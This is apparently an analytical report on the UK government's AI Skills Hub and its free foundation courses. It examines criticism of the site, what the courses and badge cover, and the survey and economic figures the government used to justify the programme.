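The course disappeared from the Hub soon after Lovelace asked DSIT about it, he reports in *UK government is embroiled in controversy over flagship AI training hub*. VinciWorks, the London training company that made the course, told him it had written it for a worldwide audience. VinciWorks had no agreement with the Hub and said nobody had consulted it before the listing appeared. It corrected the course to make clear that fair use is an American doctrine. DSIT said it had temporarily taken the course down to review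 it under "our framework".

The fault was therefore confirmed by the company that made the course, and dealt with within hours.

Lovelace also asked whether DSIT or PwC was responsible for the Hub, and whether DSIT had reviewed the content before launch. DSIT's brief reply answered neither question.

The Hub may not have needed VinciWorks's permission to link to its course, although some critics assumed that it had infringed the company's rights. In the UK, linking to material that its owner has put on the open web does not normally infringe copyright. But PwC would have been wise to ask, because VinciWorks could have warned it that the course was not meant for British learners.

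The other reports of bad listings are less well supported. According to EVinfo, the Telegraph found courses that did not exist or that nobody could complete, some more than two decades old and others that required attending workshops in rural Canada. Computer Weekly's contributors wrote that some courses were ten years old, missing or of very poor quality, and Carmi and four colleagues wrote that the Hub "reportedly" had fake ones. All five also signed the Computer Weekly article, so those two accounts are not independent. None of the three accounts names a missing course, and DSIT does not appear to have confirmed any.

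The reports are still plausible. In any list of almost 600 links to other people's websites, some will stop working. UKRI had also asked for an archive, which can reasonably include old material, though a list of recommendations for beginners should not. UKRI had the power to act, because PwC had agreed to work with reasonable skill and care and to obtain any licences and consents it needed. If UKRI told PwC that it had broken those terms, PwC would have five working days to propose a remedy. UKRI has not said publicly whether it ever told PwC this.

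### Design and accessibility

Content Design London, a company that specialises in clear online writing, held a group review of the Hub on LinkedIn and reported the results in *AI Skills Hub*. Designers from organisations including the BBC and Citizens Advice said what confused them about the site. This is a quick way to find obvious problems, but the company did not watch members of the public use the Hub, and some complaints were matters of taste, such as one about the music in a video.

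The more serious complaints were about basic things visitors need to know. Reviewers could not tell whether the site was called Skills Boost or Skills Hub, and a Google search brought up several competing government pages. They found the navigation circular. The site's stated audience was variously everyone, UK workers, and staff of small and medium-sized businesses, but the registration form had questions about agriculture, construction, transport and the creative industries. Those questions make sense to someone who knows the Hub's origins in BridgeAI, but a hospital porter looking for free training could reasonably think the site was not for him.

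Content Design London concluded that the Hub should have been a single page with 14 links, which a content designer could write in a morning. Such a page would have worked well for people looking for the foundation courses, but it would not have replaced the wider catalogue or the research that UKRI also bought.

Critics were confident that the Hub had accessibility failings but gave few details. Content Design London called the failings shameful and too basic to go through at length. It repeated in *The public deserves services that are useful, usable and safe* that the Hub "fails basic accessibility standards". Its reviewers described a page whose headings were out of order, which matters because many blind people use headings to move around a page with a screen reader. Kalam offered stronger evidence, reporting that PwC itself admitted the site did not fully meet accessibility standards.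 UK law requires public bodies to make their websites accessible, unless that would be a disproportionate burden, and to publish a statement of known failings.

Kalam also found that the button for enrolling on a course was tiny, and that a user who missed it and scrolled down would reach a comment section. The "Skills & Training Gap Analysis" linked at the top of the site was closed to the public, although a gap analysis was one of the main things UKRI had asked for. He guessed that someone had produced the site carelessly with an AI coding tool. The comment section, at least, has a more ordinary explanation, since the Hub runs on Invision Community, a ready-made product for building online forums, where a comment box under every item is normal.

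Farmer, in *Is the UK's "free AI training" platform actually helping your people*, tested the route a learner would follow. She chose the beginner level, answered some broad questions and soon reached data science, computational thinking and machine learning. FE Week likewise found *Mathematics of Machine Learning* among the free courses for beginners. Farmer also had to use several providers' websites, each with its own login and teaching style. She expected many people to give up, and she may well be right, but only the missing completion figures could confirm it.

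Farmer sells AI training to employers, so she has a reason to tell them a free website is not enough. But her advice was moderate. She suggested that employers use the Hub as an optional library and build their own training around the tasks their staff do.

### Who holds users' data

UKRI is the Hub's "data controller", meaning it decides how and why the site uses people's personal information. PwC, as the "processor", handles the information on UKRI's behalf. Invision stores it within the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Lloyd set out these arrangements on 27 February 2026, in an answer published by Parallel Parliament, after a peer asked where the data was and which companies would have access to it.

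Lloyd said that UKRI shares the data only where the law permits, for example with service providers such as Invision or when a regulation requires it. This is fairly ordinary, and nothing in her answer suggests that the technology companies receive a list of the Hub's users.

But her answer covered only the Hub. Learners who follow a link to a Microsoft or Amazon course will often have to open an account with that company, which then collects information under its own privacy policy. For most learners, the company's data collection probably matters more than the Hub's, because the company can see which lessons they take and how well they do, while the Hub may hold little more than their registration details and a record of what they looked at.

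### After the contract's end date

The Hub stayed open after PwC's contract reached its original end date of 31 March 2026. Narayan's April figure shows people were still registering, and DSIT described the Hub as an existing service in August. UKRI could extend the contract by up to 12 months with at least a month's notice to PwC, so it had to decide by about the end of February, when criticism was at its height. It probably did extend the contract, since someone had to keep the site running, but it does not seem to have published a notice of the extension.

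On 5 June 2026, DSIT began consulting suppliers about replacing the separate AI Skills Boost and AI Skills Hub services with one website. This would end the confusion over names that Content Design London's reviewers had noticed. DSIT issued the tender in August under its own name, although Burnham had abolished the department in July.

Much of the tender reads like a response to the critics, although DSIT did not present it as one. The new supplier must check the quality of courses and providers, review the content regularly and maintain the catalogue. It must also meet accessibility requirements and offer self-assessment tools and personalised routes through the courses. DSIT also asked for "website discovery", the stage when designers find out what users need before building anything.

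The tender also suggests that the Hub never became self-sustaining as UKRI had hoped, since the government expected to fund its replacement until March 2029. DSIT can end the new contract at 12-month intervals or extend it by up to a year, to March 2030. Work was due to start in October 2026, but the government had apparently not announced a winner by early December. If UKRI used the full extension with PwC, that contract runs until 31 March 2027, which leaves less than four months for a new supplier to take over.

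## What the foundation courses teach and what the badge shows

Computer Weekly pointed out that only 14 of the 595 courses on the AI Skills Hub had passed Skills England's check when the government opened it to the whole country. These 14 are the foundation courses, which the government recommends to beginners and which lead to the AI foundations badge. They are also the only part of AI Skills Boost with a published standard for what a learner should know by the end.

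### The six skills

Skills England's *AI foundation skills for work benchmark* (2026) groups the skills into three domains, with two skills in each. The examples in this table are illustrative and are all set in the office of a small plumbing firm.

| Domain | Skill | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Writing clear instructions for AI tools | Asking a chatbot for a polite payment reminder, and giving it the amount, the due date and a word limit |
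| Technical | Using AI tools to support routine processes and tasks | Turning notes from phone calls into a list of the week's jobs |
| Non-technical | Using simple software that automates work tasks | Setting the booking system to text customers the day before a visit |
| Non-technical | Adjusting how an AI tool works to get better results | Choosing a more formal tone, or changing the privacy settings |
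| Responsible and ethical | Understanding the risks and consequences of using AI | Keeping customers' bank details out of a public chatbot |
| Responsible and ethical | Analysing information using AI tools | Asking for a summary of last year's repairs, then checking the totals against the invoices |

The skills are modest because Skills England wrote the list for people using "simple AI tools". Some of its labels are odd, since writing a clear request counts as technical and changing privacy settings does not.

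The last skill, analysing information, is the least clearly defined. In the benchmark, Skills England says it includes recognising trends, checking AI outputs for accuracy and spotting errors. Phil Smith, the agency's chair, described it on a UK government blog the same day as using simple AI dashboards to interpret data trends. He did not mention checking, so a course could fit his description without teaching learners to check AI outputs for errors.

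Skills England also set no minimum length or level of difficulty. A course could cover "Understanding the risks" with one sentence about mistakes or an hour on privacy, bias and copyright. The benchmark is therefore closer to a list of topics than to a measure of skill.

It may also become outdated quickly. In the UK government's January release, the UK head of Salesforce already described workers managing autonomous AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own. Skills England's example of automation, by contrast, is sending reminders. Someone who lets an agent answer suppliers' emails also has to decide what it may do without approval, and the six skills don't include this.

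### Where the benchmark came from

Skills England built the benchmark from a framework in its October 2025 report, *AI skills for the UK workforce*, which it produced with Nisreen Ameen of Royal Holloway, University of London. The framework sorts AI skills into the same three domains but separates them into entry, middle and managerial job levels, while the benchmark has a single level. Smith wrote that industry experts helped to develop the benchmark but did not name them.

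The report found that many employers, especially small and medium-sized ones, did not really understand what AI skills were or what their staff needed to learn. Six skills in plain English are a reasonable response, because a small business owner can read them in two minutes. But DSIT and PwC made poor use of them. Content Design London's reviewers complained that the Hub did not make clear to first-time visitors what they would learn or be able to do afterwards. A short list of the six skills would have answered most of that complaint.

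The badge is based on a benchmark that officially applies only to England, but adults anywhere in the UK can take the courses and earn it. *Free AI training for all adults* (Marjoribanks, 2026), for example, recommended the courses to members of ICAS, the Scottish chartered accountants' body.

Sue Pember of HOLEX told Patel that she could not see how the courses aligned with national standards for digital skills, which raised questions about their consistency and about what a learner should take next. One such standard is the Essential Digital Skills Framework. FutureDotNow's *How to be work-ready in the age of AI* describes a version that includes AI and consists of 25 practical work tasks. In a project in South-West England, jobseekers learned the tasks through workshops with tutors, one-to-one coaching and supported practice.

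The six AI skills assume that a person can already use a computer or phone with some confidence. Skills England did not explain in the benchmark how they fit with the basic skills that come first. Someone who struggles to attach a file to an email would probably be better off starting with those basic skills.

### How Skills England checked the courses

The government has not explained how the check worked. Its January release used the word "checked", and Smith used "assessed". Industry partners were using the benchmark to create courses, according to the page that introduces it, Skills England's *AI foundation skills for work* (2026). But Smith wrote of courses "chosen" for the programme, which suggests some already existed.

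Neither Smith nor DSIT said whether the checkers took the courses or only read the companies' descriptions of them. They also did not say whether any course failed, or how much teaching was enough to cover a skill. That threshold matters most for the shortest courses, where a single slide might have to count.

Smith said Skills England had worked "rapidly" with technology companies to make sure the chosen courses were good enough. This is a sensible way to fill gaps in a course before the public sees it, but it makes the check less independent than "assessed" implies, because the agency was helping to improve the courses it was judging. Smith also co-chairs the Digital Skills Council, an advisory body whose members include senior figures from Multiverse and techUK, both partners in AI Skills Boost. That is not improper, but it is a good reason to publish the assessment method.

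The head of IBM in the UK went further than the government and said his company was "delighted to be accredited". In education, accreditation usually means that an outside body inspects a course or provider against published rules and can withdraw its approval. Skills England has not described such a process for these courses.

A table showing which lesson in each course teaches each of the six skills would answer most of these questions. If Skills England checked the courses carefully, it presumably has something like this already.

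### Completion, with no required test

A learner earns the badge by completing one course that covers all six skills. None of the official descriptions of the badge mentions a test. A company may require learners to pass a quiz to finish its course, so some badge holders will have passed one, but the badge itself does not require it.

People need to finish only one of the 14 courses, though The Independent's *How to sign up for the UK government’s free AI courses scheme* (2026) could give the impression that they must finish them all. Wade (2026), in *Free AI classes now open to every UK adult*, found that signing up took less than five minutes and wrote that a blue badge in the catalogue marked the courses covering all six skills.

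SAS, one of the founding partners, has its own badge with a confusingly similar name, the *AI Foundations Knowledge Badge*. Unlike the government's badge, it requires some proof of knowledge. To earn it, a person must pass an open-book, multiple-choice test on responsible AI, what generative AI can and cannot do, and how SAS's own tools fit in.

Skills England said in the benchmark that the courses and badges help employers know that workers can use simple AI tools in a "safe, effective and responsible way". Smith wrote that the badge confirms people "have learned" all the foundation skills. Both claims are too strong for a badge that doesn't require a test. An employer can reasonably conclude that the holder chose to take an introductory course and finished it. That shows some interest and perhaps some initiative, but not whether the holder would notice an invented figure in a report.

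Learning News' *Government-backed AI benchmarks raise new questions for corporate learning* compared a new recruit who has the badge to one who has a first aid or health and safety certificate. The badge is portable in the same way, since people can put it on a CV or LinkedIn profile and take it from job to job. But a first aid certificate is better evidence of practical skill, because a trainer on a workplace course normally watches people perform resuscitation before passing them.

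Learning News was more cautious, saying that employers must still explain how AI fits into each role, which data staff may use, when a person must make the decision and who is responsible for the result. A general course can't teach a payroll clerk her own company's rules on salary data. An employer could test what a badge holder can do in about five minutes by asking them to correct an AI-written letter with three mistakes in it.

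### The fourteen courses

At least five large companies supplied foundation courses for the January launch. Smith named Accenture, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and The Independent added Amazon. The UK government did not list the titles in its announcement. Wade named four of the longer courses on offer that day:

- *Digital Skills: Artificial Intelligence*, from Accenture
- *Getting started with AI*, from IBM
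- *Introduction to Generative AI*, from Google
- *Learn AI for Business Success*, which Microsoft made with Founderz, a Spanish online business school

These courses were probably among the fourteen, although Wade did not say which ones carried the blue badge. She said they covered the evolution of AI, how to write instructions for it and how to use it in real work.

Courses that lead to the same badge vary widely in length. The government said some took under 20 minutes, and The Independent gave a range of 20 minutes to nine hours. If the time were divided evenly among the six skills, a 20-minute course would spend three minutes and 20 seconds on each, and a nine-hour course an hour and a half. In three minutes, a teacher can warn people that chatbots make things up and perhaps show one example, but learners will hardly have time to practise finding a mistake.

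Judging by their titles, the courses seem to mix general teaching and product training. Those from Google, Accenture and IBM look general. Patel found that the free beginner courses on the Hub included *Gemini for Google Workspace*, which is plainly about using Google's AI model in Google's office software, though it may not be one of the fourteen. Carmi and colleagues and Computer Weekly's contributors said all fourteen promoted the suppliers' platforms and taught people to use them, but gave no examples of such lessons.

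The courses have to use some real products, because nobody can practise changing an AI tool's settings without opening one. Some skills transfer to other products better than others. Someone who has learned to give Microsoft's chatbot clear instructions can do the same with Google's, and checking figures is useful with any tool. Menus and automation software differ more between products, so lessons on those are more likely to tie the learner to one supplier.

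### A short course and a long one

Two company courses, compared here with the benchmark, show that a course's length is a poor guide to what it covers. Careers360's *Accenture Courses & Certifications 2026* describes Accenture's *Digital Skills: Artificial Intelligence* as three weeks of study at two hours a week, or about six hours. Salesforce's *AI Fluency Fundamentals* takes about 40 minutes. Salesforce is a founding partner and aims the course at ordinary users, but the course is not confirmed as one of the fourteen. The table compares the topics in each course's public description with the six skills.

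| Skill | Salesforce, about 40 minutes | Accenture, about 6 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Writing instructions | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Routine tasks | Probably, under "Applications of AI" | Probably, through examples of AI in use |
| Automating tasks | Probably, under "AI Agents" | Not mentioned |
| Adjusting a tool | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Risks and consequences | Yes, under "AI Ethics and Trust" | Yes, through AI's drawbacks and the ethics of responsible AI |
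| Analysing information | Probably, under "AI Analytics" and "Critical Thinking and Problem Solving" | Not mentioned |

Going by these descriptions, the 40-minute course covers four of the six skills and the six-hour course covers two. Both descriptions are short, and the lessons may well cover more. Accenture's course probably does, because Wade mentioned writing instructions as a topic in its group of courses. But the descriptions alone would not justify giving either course the badge.

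The two courses also seem to have different aims. Salesforce promises to move people from knowing about AI to using it fluently in everyday work, and lists Agentforce, its own system for building AI agents, as the related product. Accenture's course spends more time on what AI is, what it does well and badly, and how to use it responsibly. An employer in a hurry would probably choose the Salesforce course, while the programme's critics would probably prefer Accenture's, even though it looks like the weaker match for the benchmark.

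### Rights, harms and the choice not to use AI

Carmi and colleagues think the foundation courses teach the wrong things, however well they match the benchmark. They argued in February 2026 that the courses train people to be better workers and consumers, but seemed to leave out people's rights, how to negotiate over the use of AI, how to use it for the good of a community, and whether to use it at all.

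They had raised this in July 2025, before the benchmark existed, when they and others, led by the campaign group Connected by Data, wrote to the government asking for accessible and independent teaching materials. They wanted people to learn about AI where they encounter it, and to learn "not just how to adopt and use AI". According to Computer Weekly's contributors, the education and technology departments agreed to meet the letter's writers, then withdrew the offer.

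A recruiter who takes a foundation course might learn to summarise applications with a chatbot and check the summaries for mistakes. Carmi and colleagues would also want her to ask whether an AI system should be sorting applicants at all, and would want the applicants to know what they can do if it rejects them unfairly. An illustrator might want to know whether a company built its image generator on other artists' work without permission. Carmi and colleagues found it contradictory that the Hub courted the creative industries after many artists had campaigned against this use of their work.

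The benchmark covers part of what they want. Skills England says understanding the risks helps people decide when to rely on AI and when to use their own judgement. Two weeks before the launch, Narayan told MPs that the training would include responsible and ethical use, according to Parallel Parliament. Sage, the accounting software company, says its foundation course covers when businesses should and shouldn't use AI.

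So the complaint that the programme ignores the choice not to use AI is too sweeping. The complaint about rights is stronger because none of the six skills covers what workers can demand from an employer or what members of the public can do about an unfair automated decision.

Carmi and colleagues are also right that the suppliers have a conflict of interest. Microsoft has good reason to teach people to check its chatbot's answers, since embarrassing mistakes put customers off, but much less reason to explain when a cheaper rival or a spreadsheet would work better. An independent teacher would not have this conflict, though some of the critics have a stake in the question too.

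### Dependence on American suppliers

Computer Weekly's contributors objected that the courses would make Britain more dependent on American technology companies. They thought this contradicted the government's stated wish for the country to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker". They noted that Liz Kendall had said in her Bloomberg speech that AI was too important for Britain to depend entirely on other countries, and had then promoted adopting technology from abroad. They also cited Microsoft's admission that US authorities can compel American cloud companies to hand over data, wherever it is stored.

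Both articles said the fourteen courses came exclusively from big American organisations, which is broadly right but not exact. Founderz is Spanish, and Accenture has its headquarters in Dublin, although its shares trade in New York and many people think of it as American. Sage is British, and its *AI Fundamentals for Business* is among the Hub's recommended foundation courses. Sage's article about the course is undated, so the course may have joined the list after January, although Sage's chief executive mentioned an AI Fundamentals course in the January release.

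Carmi and colleagues supported the argument about dependence with US court documents that include a slide about winning young users' loyalty early, from when Google was promoting its software in schools. The slide concerned children, but it shows that at least one of the partners has seen education as a way to gain customers. For adults who already use Microsoft or Google software at work, a short course is unlikely to create dependence, though it may well deepen it.

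An employer makes a more important choice later, when it decides which AI system to buy and build its work around. A hospital that stores patient records with an American company has much more at stake than a porter who learns to draft emails with an American company's AI. If Britain wants more control over its AI, rules on what hospitals and banks buy would probably achieve more than changing the supplier of a 20-minute course. The courses could still help by telling learners, under "risks and consequences", that their data may be subject to another country's laws.

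### The case for short, practical courses

Smith made much of the case for the programme to MPs on the Work and Pensions Committee in April 2026. He said that 40% of UK companies do no training and that spending on training is half the European average. He said small firms often give up on the skills system because it is too complicated. He also described "a general misunderstanding and trepidation about AI", which Skills England was trying to replace with confidence and capability.

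The best argument for the programme is that, without a free course from Google, a worker at one of those companies may get no course at all. The courses have no entry requirements and can fit into a lunch break. Marjoribanks reported that accountants were keen to use more AI but said a lack of training was holding them back. A short introduction could get some of them started, even if it taught them little about their rights.

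The companies could also act quickly because they already had courses and websites that could handle large numbers of people. Skills England published its framework in October and its benchmark in January. Community organisations might teach the subject better, but they would have needed money, staff and time to reach the whole country.

Sage says Tyne Chease, a British food company, used Sage's AI to chase invoices, got paid up to seven days faster and saved about 14 hours of administration a week. This example is marketing for Sage's software, not evidence about its course, and Sage does not say that anyone at the company took the training. It shows the kind of small improvement the employers' side has in mind, which a business owner will find easier to picture than a promise of national productivity.

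By April, Skills England had also developed a longer AI apprenticeship and three short apprenticeship units in AI, which employers can pay for from the apprenticeship levy. Someone who needs more than a foundation course may therefore be able to take more substantial training, if their employer is willing to use it.

Other responses to the launch fell between the two sides. eWeek's *UK Launches Free AI Training for Every Adult in the Country* (2026) reported that Roa Powell of the Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank, said short technical courses were not enough and workers also needed judgement, critical thinking and leadership. Sharron Gunn, the head of BCS, the computing professionals' body, wanted company boards to understand technology far better. Her point is good because a junior employee who has learned about the risks of AI can do little if the directors have already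 bought a bad system.

### What an inspection of the courses could settle

Someone independent could quickly settle several of these arguments by taking all fourteen courses and publishing notes. They could record who made each course, which products the exercises use and whether there is a test. They could also record whether learners practise finding mistakes or are only told that mistakes happen, and whether any lesson mentions British law or reasons to leave a task to a person. Each course takes at most nine hours, so the work would take one person about three weeks.

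An inspection might help the government, because critics would have to drop some of their claims if most of the lessons turned out to be general and several taught people when not to use AI. But if the 20-minute courses covered two or three skills properly and rushed through the rest, Skills England would need to lengthen them or stop awarding the same badge for them as for a nine-hour course. The notes could not show whether people work differently afterwards. That would require a study of the learners.

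The deeper disagreement is about what publicly backed training is for, which the content of the lessons can't settle. The UK government's stated aims are to help workers adapt and to spread the use of AI, and a course that teaches a bookkeeper to draft reminders with AI and check the totals meets them. Carmi and colleagues think the public also needs to be able to question AI, refuse it and have a say in how others use it.

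The two views overlap more than they seem to, because "helping workers adapt" could easily include teaching them about their rights. The government already has trade unionists advising it on AI and work, and they could write a short lesson on what to ask when an employer brings in a new AI system. That would fill a gap in the benchmark at little cost, but it would not satisfy people who think companies that sell AI shouldn't teach the public about it.

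## The surveys and economic estimates used to justify the programme

The government's January 2026 press release used figures from several surveys to argue for training. It said only 21% of UK workers felt confident using AI at work and one in six businesses used it. In the same release, the Federation of Small Businesses said 46% of small firms lacked the skills or knowledge to use AI well. The newest of these figures was almost nine months old and the oldest more than two years old, and AI use had grown quickly in the meantime.

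### The 21% of workers

The research company Ipsos collected the 21% figure between 29 February and 7 March 2024, almost two years before the government quoted it. *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Fenton, Bellamy and Radukic, 2026) reports that Ipsos surveyed 1,189 adults and asked the 591 who were in work "how confident do you feel in your ability to use" AI tools in their workplace. Of these workers, 21% felt confident, 25% felt unconfident and 49% chose neither. "Only 21%" is accurate, but it could wrongly suggest that the other 79% felt unable to use AI. Many of those who chose neither may not have tried it, since 40% said they had never used AI at work.

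Ipsos chose people at random from its panel, which is better than letting volunteers sign up. With 591 respondents, the margin of error is a little over three percentage points.

In the same survey, 84% of people in work had done no AI training in the previous 12 months. This was a stronger argument for the programme, but the government left it out of its press release.

The Ipsos research also gives some idea of what to teach. Workers thought the most important skills were understanding the risks of AI, keeping information private and judging whether its answers were accurate. Of the members of the public who considered each skill important, 40% felt confident communicating with AI systems, but only 15% felt confident keeping their information safe while using them. A short course that spends most of its time on how to write instructions for AI is therefore teaching the skill people already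 felt most confident about.

Confidence is also a poor measure of whether training worked. Someone who has just learned how often chatbots invent facts may feel less confident but use them better. Henley Business School's *New survey finds AI acceptance on the rise but workers remain overwhelmed* reported that the 2,900 full-time workers it surveyed in 2026 were less confident about AI than workers a year earlier, though slightly more optimistic. About 61% still felt overwhelmed by the pace of change. Henley's survey can't be compared directly with the Ipsos one, but it suggests that confidence doesn't automatically rise as AI spreads.

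### One in six businesses

The one-in-six figure comes from DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*, a phone survey of 3,500 private businesses with at least five employees. Interviewers asked to speak to the person responsible for technology. Of the businesses, 16% used at least one AI technology, 5% planned to and 80% did neither. The government dated this to "mid-2025", which is a little late, because the interviews ran from 12 February to 2 May.

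DSIT acknowledged that this method misses "shadow" use, such as when an employee drafts emails with a chatbot without telling anyone. The method therefore probably understates how many workers were using AI, though it may be a fair measure of how many firms had decided to adopt it.

The survey only partly supports the case for training. Limited skills were one of the two most common reasons for not adopting AI, but the other was that businesses saw no need for it, and 51% of all businesses said AI wasn't relevant to them. A roofing firm that considers AI irrelevant is unlikely to send its staff on an AI course, and may first need to see another roofer save money by using it.

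### Why micro businesses were "45% less likely" to use AI

The UK government calculated this figure from a different survey, run by the ONS, in which 44.4% of large businesses (250 or more employees) and 24.3% of micro businesses (fewer than ten) used AI. The rate among micro businesses was 20.1 percentage points lower than the rate among large ones, which makes it 45% lower in relative terms (20.1 is 45.3% of 44.4).

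The government put this claim straight after "one in six", but the two contradict each other. If 24.3% of the smallest firms used AI and larger firms used it more, the rate for all firms can't have been 16%.

Timing is part of the explanation. The percentages match the ONS's *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2026), which found that 25% of all businesses and 44% of large ones were using AI in late December 2025, at least seven months after DSIT finished its interviews. But the results also differed when the surveys were closer together. The ONS's *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2025) gives a share of 23% for late September, up three points from June, so it was about 20% in mid-2025, compared with the 16% DSIT had found shortly before. The surveys also differ in method, as the ONS includes firms with fewer than five employees and leaves out some industries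 that DSIT covered, such as finance and farming.

In DSIT's own survey, 14% of micro businesses and 36% of large ones used AI, so the micro rate was 61% lower. This gap is wider than the one the government gave by mixing two surveys, so using DSIT's survey alone would have strengthened its point about small firms.

### The FSB's 46%

The FSB figure appears to date from September 2023. *Redefining Intelligence* (Russell and Quist, 2024) reports an online survey of 816 FSB members, in which 46% said that they or their workforce lacked the knowledge or skills to use AI successfully. The FSB weighted the answers to match its membership, so they describe its members better than they describe small firms in general.

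The 46% seems to combine several problems. In the same survey, 32% of owners said they didn't know how AI could benefit their business, 26% said they lacked the skills to use it, and 20% were concerned about their workforce's skills. An introductory course might help with the lack of skills. It is harder to help owners who don't know how AI could benefit them, because they have to work out which jobs in their own business are worth giving to AI. Russell and Quist quoted a business consultant who complained of a "massive gap" in support with this.

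The figure is old but may still be about right. In 2026, Enterprise Nation's *One in five small businesses regularly use AI* also found that 46% of small firms named a lack of skills as an obstacle. Cost was the most common obstacle, at 53%. Free courses remove the cost of training, but firms still have to pay for software and for the time their staff spend learning.

### Adoption in 2026

Researchers repeated the one-in-six survey with 3,503 phone interviews between 7 January and 21 April 2026. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade published the results in October as *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026). The share of businesses using AI had doubled in a year, from 16% to 32%, according to Ingham's *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (2026). Because the two rounds used similar methods, this is the best measure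 of how fast the original figure went out of date.

Other surveys of AI use give very different figures, mainly because they ask different people about different kinds of use. Enterprise Nation counted small firms that use AI regularly. *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs* (Etheridge and Morais) counted any use among nearly 700 firms surveyed by the British Chambers of Commerce. *FSB says AI fears preventing small businesses from adding £42bn* (National Technology News) reported on a newer FSB survey, from November 2025. DSIT's *UK business data survey 2026* gives a rate for businesses that handle digitised data. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed senior executives in the UK and three other countries.

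| Survey | Date | Who or what it counted | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise Nation | 2026 | Small firms using AI regularly | 21% |
| ONS | June 2026 | Businesses with fewer than 10 employees | 28% |
| Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade | January to April 2026 | Businesses, by phone | 32% |
| ONS | June 2026 | Businesses with 10 or more employees | 35% |
| DSIT | 2025 to 2026 | Businesses handling digitised data | 41% |
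| Etheridge and Morais | Early 2026 | Small and medium-sized firms | Over half |
| FSB | November 2025 | Small businesses | 55% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Published 2026 | Executives of UK firms | 71% |

Figures from the top of this table can be used to argue that Britain is behind, and figures from the bottom that it is succeeding. Comparisons over time are reliable only within a single survey. In the ONS series, for example, the share of businesses with ten or more employees using AI rose from about 12% in late 2023 to 35% in June 2026. The gap by business size also narrowed slightly. By June 2026, 49% of large businesses used AI, and the rate among micro businesses was 43% lower.

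The increase is not evidence that AI Skills Boost worked, because adoption was already rising before June 2025 and the interviews for the 2026 survey began three weeks before the foundation courses opened.

Most of this use is still limited. The ONS found that, among businesses with ten or more employees that used AI, only 10% used it extensively and 15% said more than half their staff used it in their daily work. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues personally used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

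Only 11% of businesses with ten or more employees told the ONS that more than half their workforce had received AI training. Among firms that saw a lack of expertise as a barrier, 62% were training or retraining staff, compared with 26% of firms that reported no barriers. These figures support the programme better than those in the January press release, because they show that many businesses now have AI but haven't taught most of their staff to use it.

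### The forecast of 10 million workers using AI by 2035

In October 2025 the UK government cited research for DSIT that predicted around 10 million workers would have AI as part of their role or responsibilities by 2035. The programme's target is also 10 million, but this is probably a coincidence, because the government attributed the increase from 7.5 million to the new partners.

If everyone who reports using AI at work is counted, Britain has already passed the forecast. The ONS cites research from early 2026 in which about 36% of UK workers reported using AI, which is roughly 12 million of the 34.3 million people in work. However, YouGov's *One in three workers in Britain say they are using AI* found that 60% of workers who use AI do "very little" of their job with it. DSIT's researchers may have meant something more demanding, such as jobs that formally include working with AI.

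The forecast helps to show who might need training. If 12 million people already use AI at work, many of them will gain more from learning to check its answers than from an introduction to AI.

### The £55 billion to £140 billion from AI across the economy

The January press release said that greater use of AI could add up to £140 billion a year to the economy. That estimate is for AI adoption across the whole country in 2030 and does not depend on how many people take the courses. The government's explainer, published the same day, gave the full range of £55 billion to £140 billion.

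DSIT started from work for the OECD. In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci and colleagues (2025) estimated that over ten years AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to the growth of labour productivity (output for a given amount of work) in the countries most exposed to it. According to a policy brief on the paper, they combined existing estimates of how much AI improves particular tasks with how much of each industry's activity AI could affect and how quickly firms might adopt it.

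DSIT then turned the OECD's growth rates into pounds in five steps. In the medium case they are:

1. **Adoption in 2030.** DSIT took adoption as 5% in 2024 and 47% in 2034, and assumed it would grow by the same proportion each year, about 25%. After six years it reaches 5% × (47 ÷ 5)^(6/10), or 19.2%.
2. **Adoption adjustment.** By 2030 adoption is 19.2 ÷ 47, or 40.8%, of its 2034 level.
3. **Ten-year productivity gain.** Extra growth of 0.97% a year compounds over ten years to 1.0097^10 − 1, or 10.1%.
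4. **Gain by 2030.** DSIT assumed that the gain arrives in line with adoption, so 40.8% of 10.1% gives 4.1%.
5. **Value in pounds.** DSIT expected the economy's gross value added (GVA), the value of what it produces minus the inputs used up, to be £2,840 billion in 2030. A gain of 4.1% on that is £117 billion.

The published assumptions for the other two cases reproduce the ends of the range.

| Case | Adoption in 2034 | Adoption in 2030 | Ten-year gain | Gain by 2030 | Value in 2030 |
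|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 30% | 14.7% | 4.0% | 1.9% | £55 billion |
| Medium | 47% | 19.2% | 10.1% | 4.1% | £117 billion |
| Rapid | 60% | 22.2% | 13.5% | 5.0% | about £140 billion |

The arithmetic is sound, but the estimate depends heavily on the first step, which assumes that adoption grows by 25% a year. At that rate, most of the new adoption comes near the end of the decade. If adoption instead rose by the same number of percentage points each year, it would reach about 30% in 2030 and the medium estimate would be about £185 billion.

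The second step probably pushes the estimate the other way. It counts the benefit of all AI use in 2030, including the 5% adoption that already existed in 2024, before any of the OECD's extra growth had happened. If DSIT had counted only the increase in adoption since 2024, its medium estimate would have been about £97 billion.

The model projects that adoption could reach only 19.2% by 2030, although business surveys found 32% of businesses using AI in early 2026, because it uses a stricter measure. *Miracle or Myth?* (2025), a presentation by the OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief, describes the official surveys they relied on as asking about core business functions and regular use. The model's medium case implies adoption of about 8% in 2026. ONS figures for June show that 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI at all, but only about 3.5% used it extensively, so whether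 Britain is ahead of the model depends on how much use counts as adoption.

The OECD also assumed that AI systems would not improve much. They have become far more capable since 2024, so even the rapid case could be too low.

DSIT called the estimate "highly uncertain" and promised to update it as new evidence emerged. The press release kept the words "potentially" and "up to" but left out the warning and the £55 billion figure. It gave the most optimistic of three cases in an announcement about free courses, so someone who read only the release might well have thought the courses were worth £140 billion.

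### The £7.5 billion from the programme itself

DSIT's estimate for the training is much smaller, at "over £7.5 billion" a year. It appears in the UK government's explainer but not in the press release. DSIT assumed that training would raise each worker's output by 1%. For 10 million workers with an average gross value added (GVA) of about £77,000 each, the 2024 figure, that comes to £7.7 billion.

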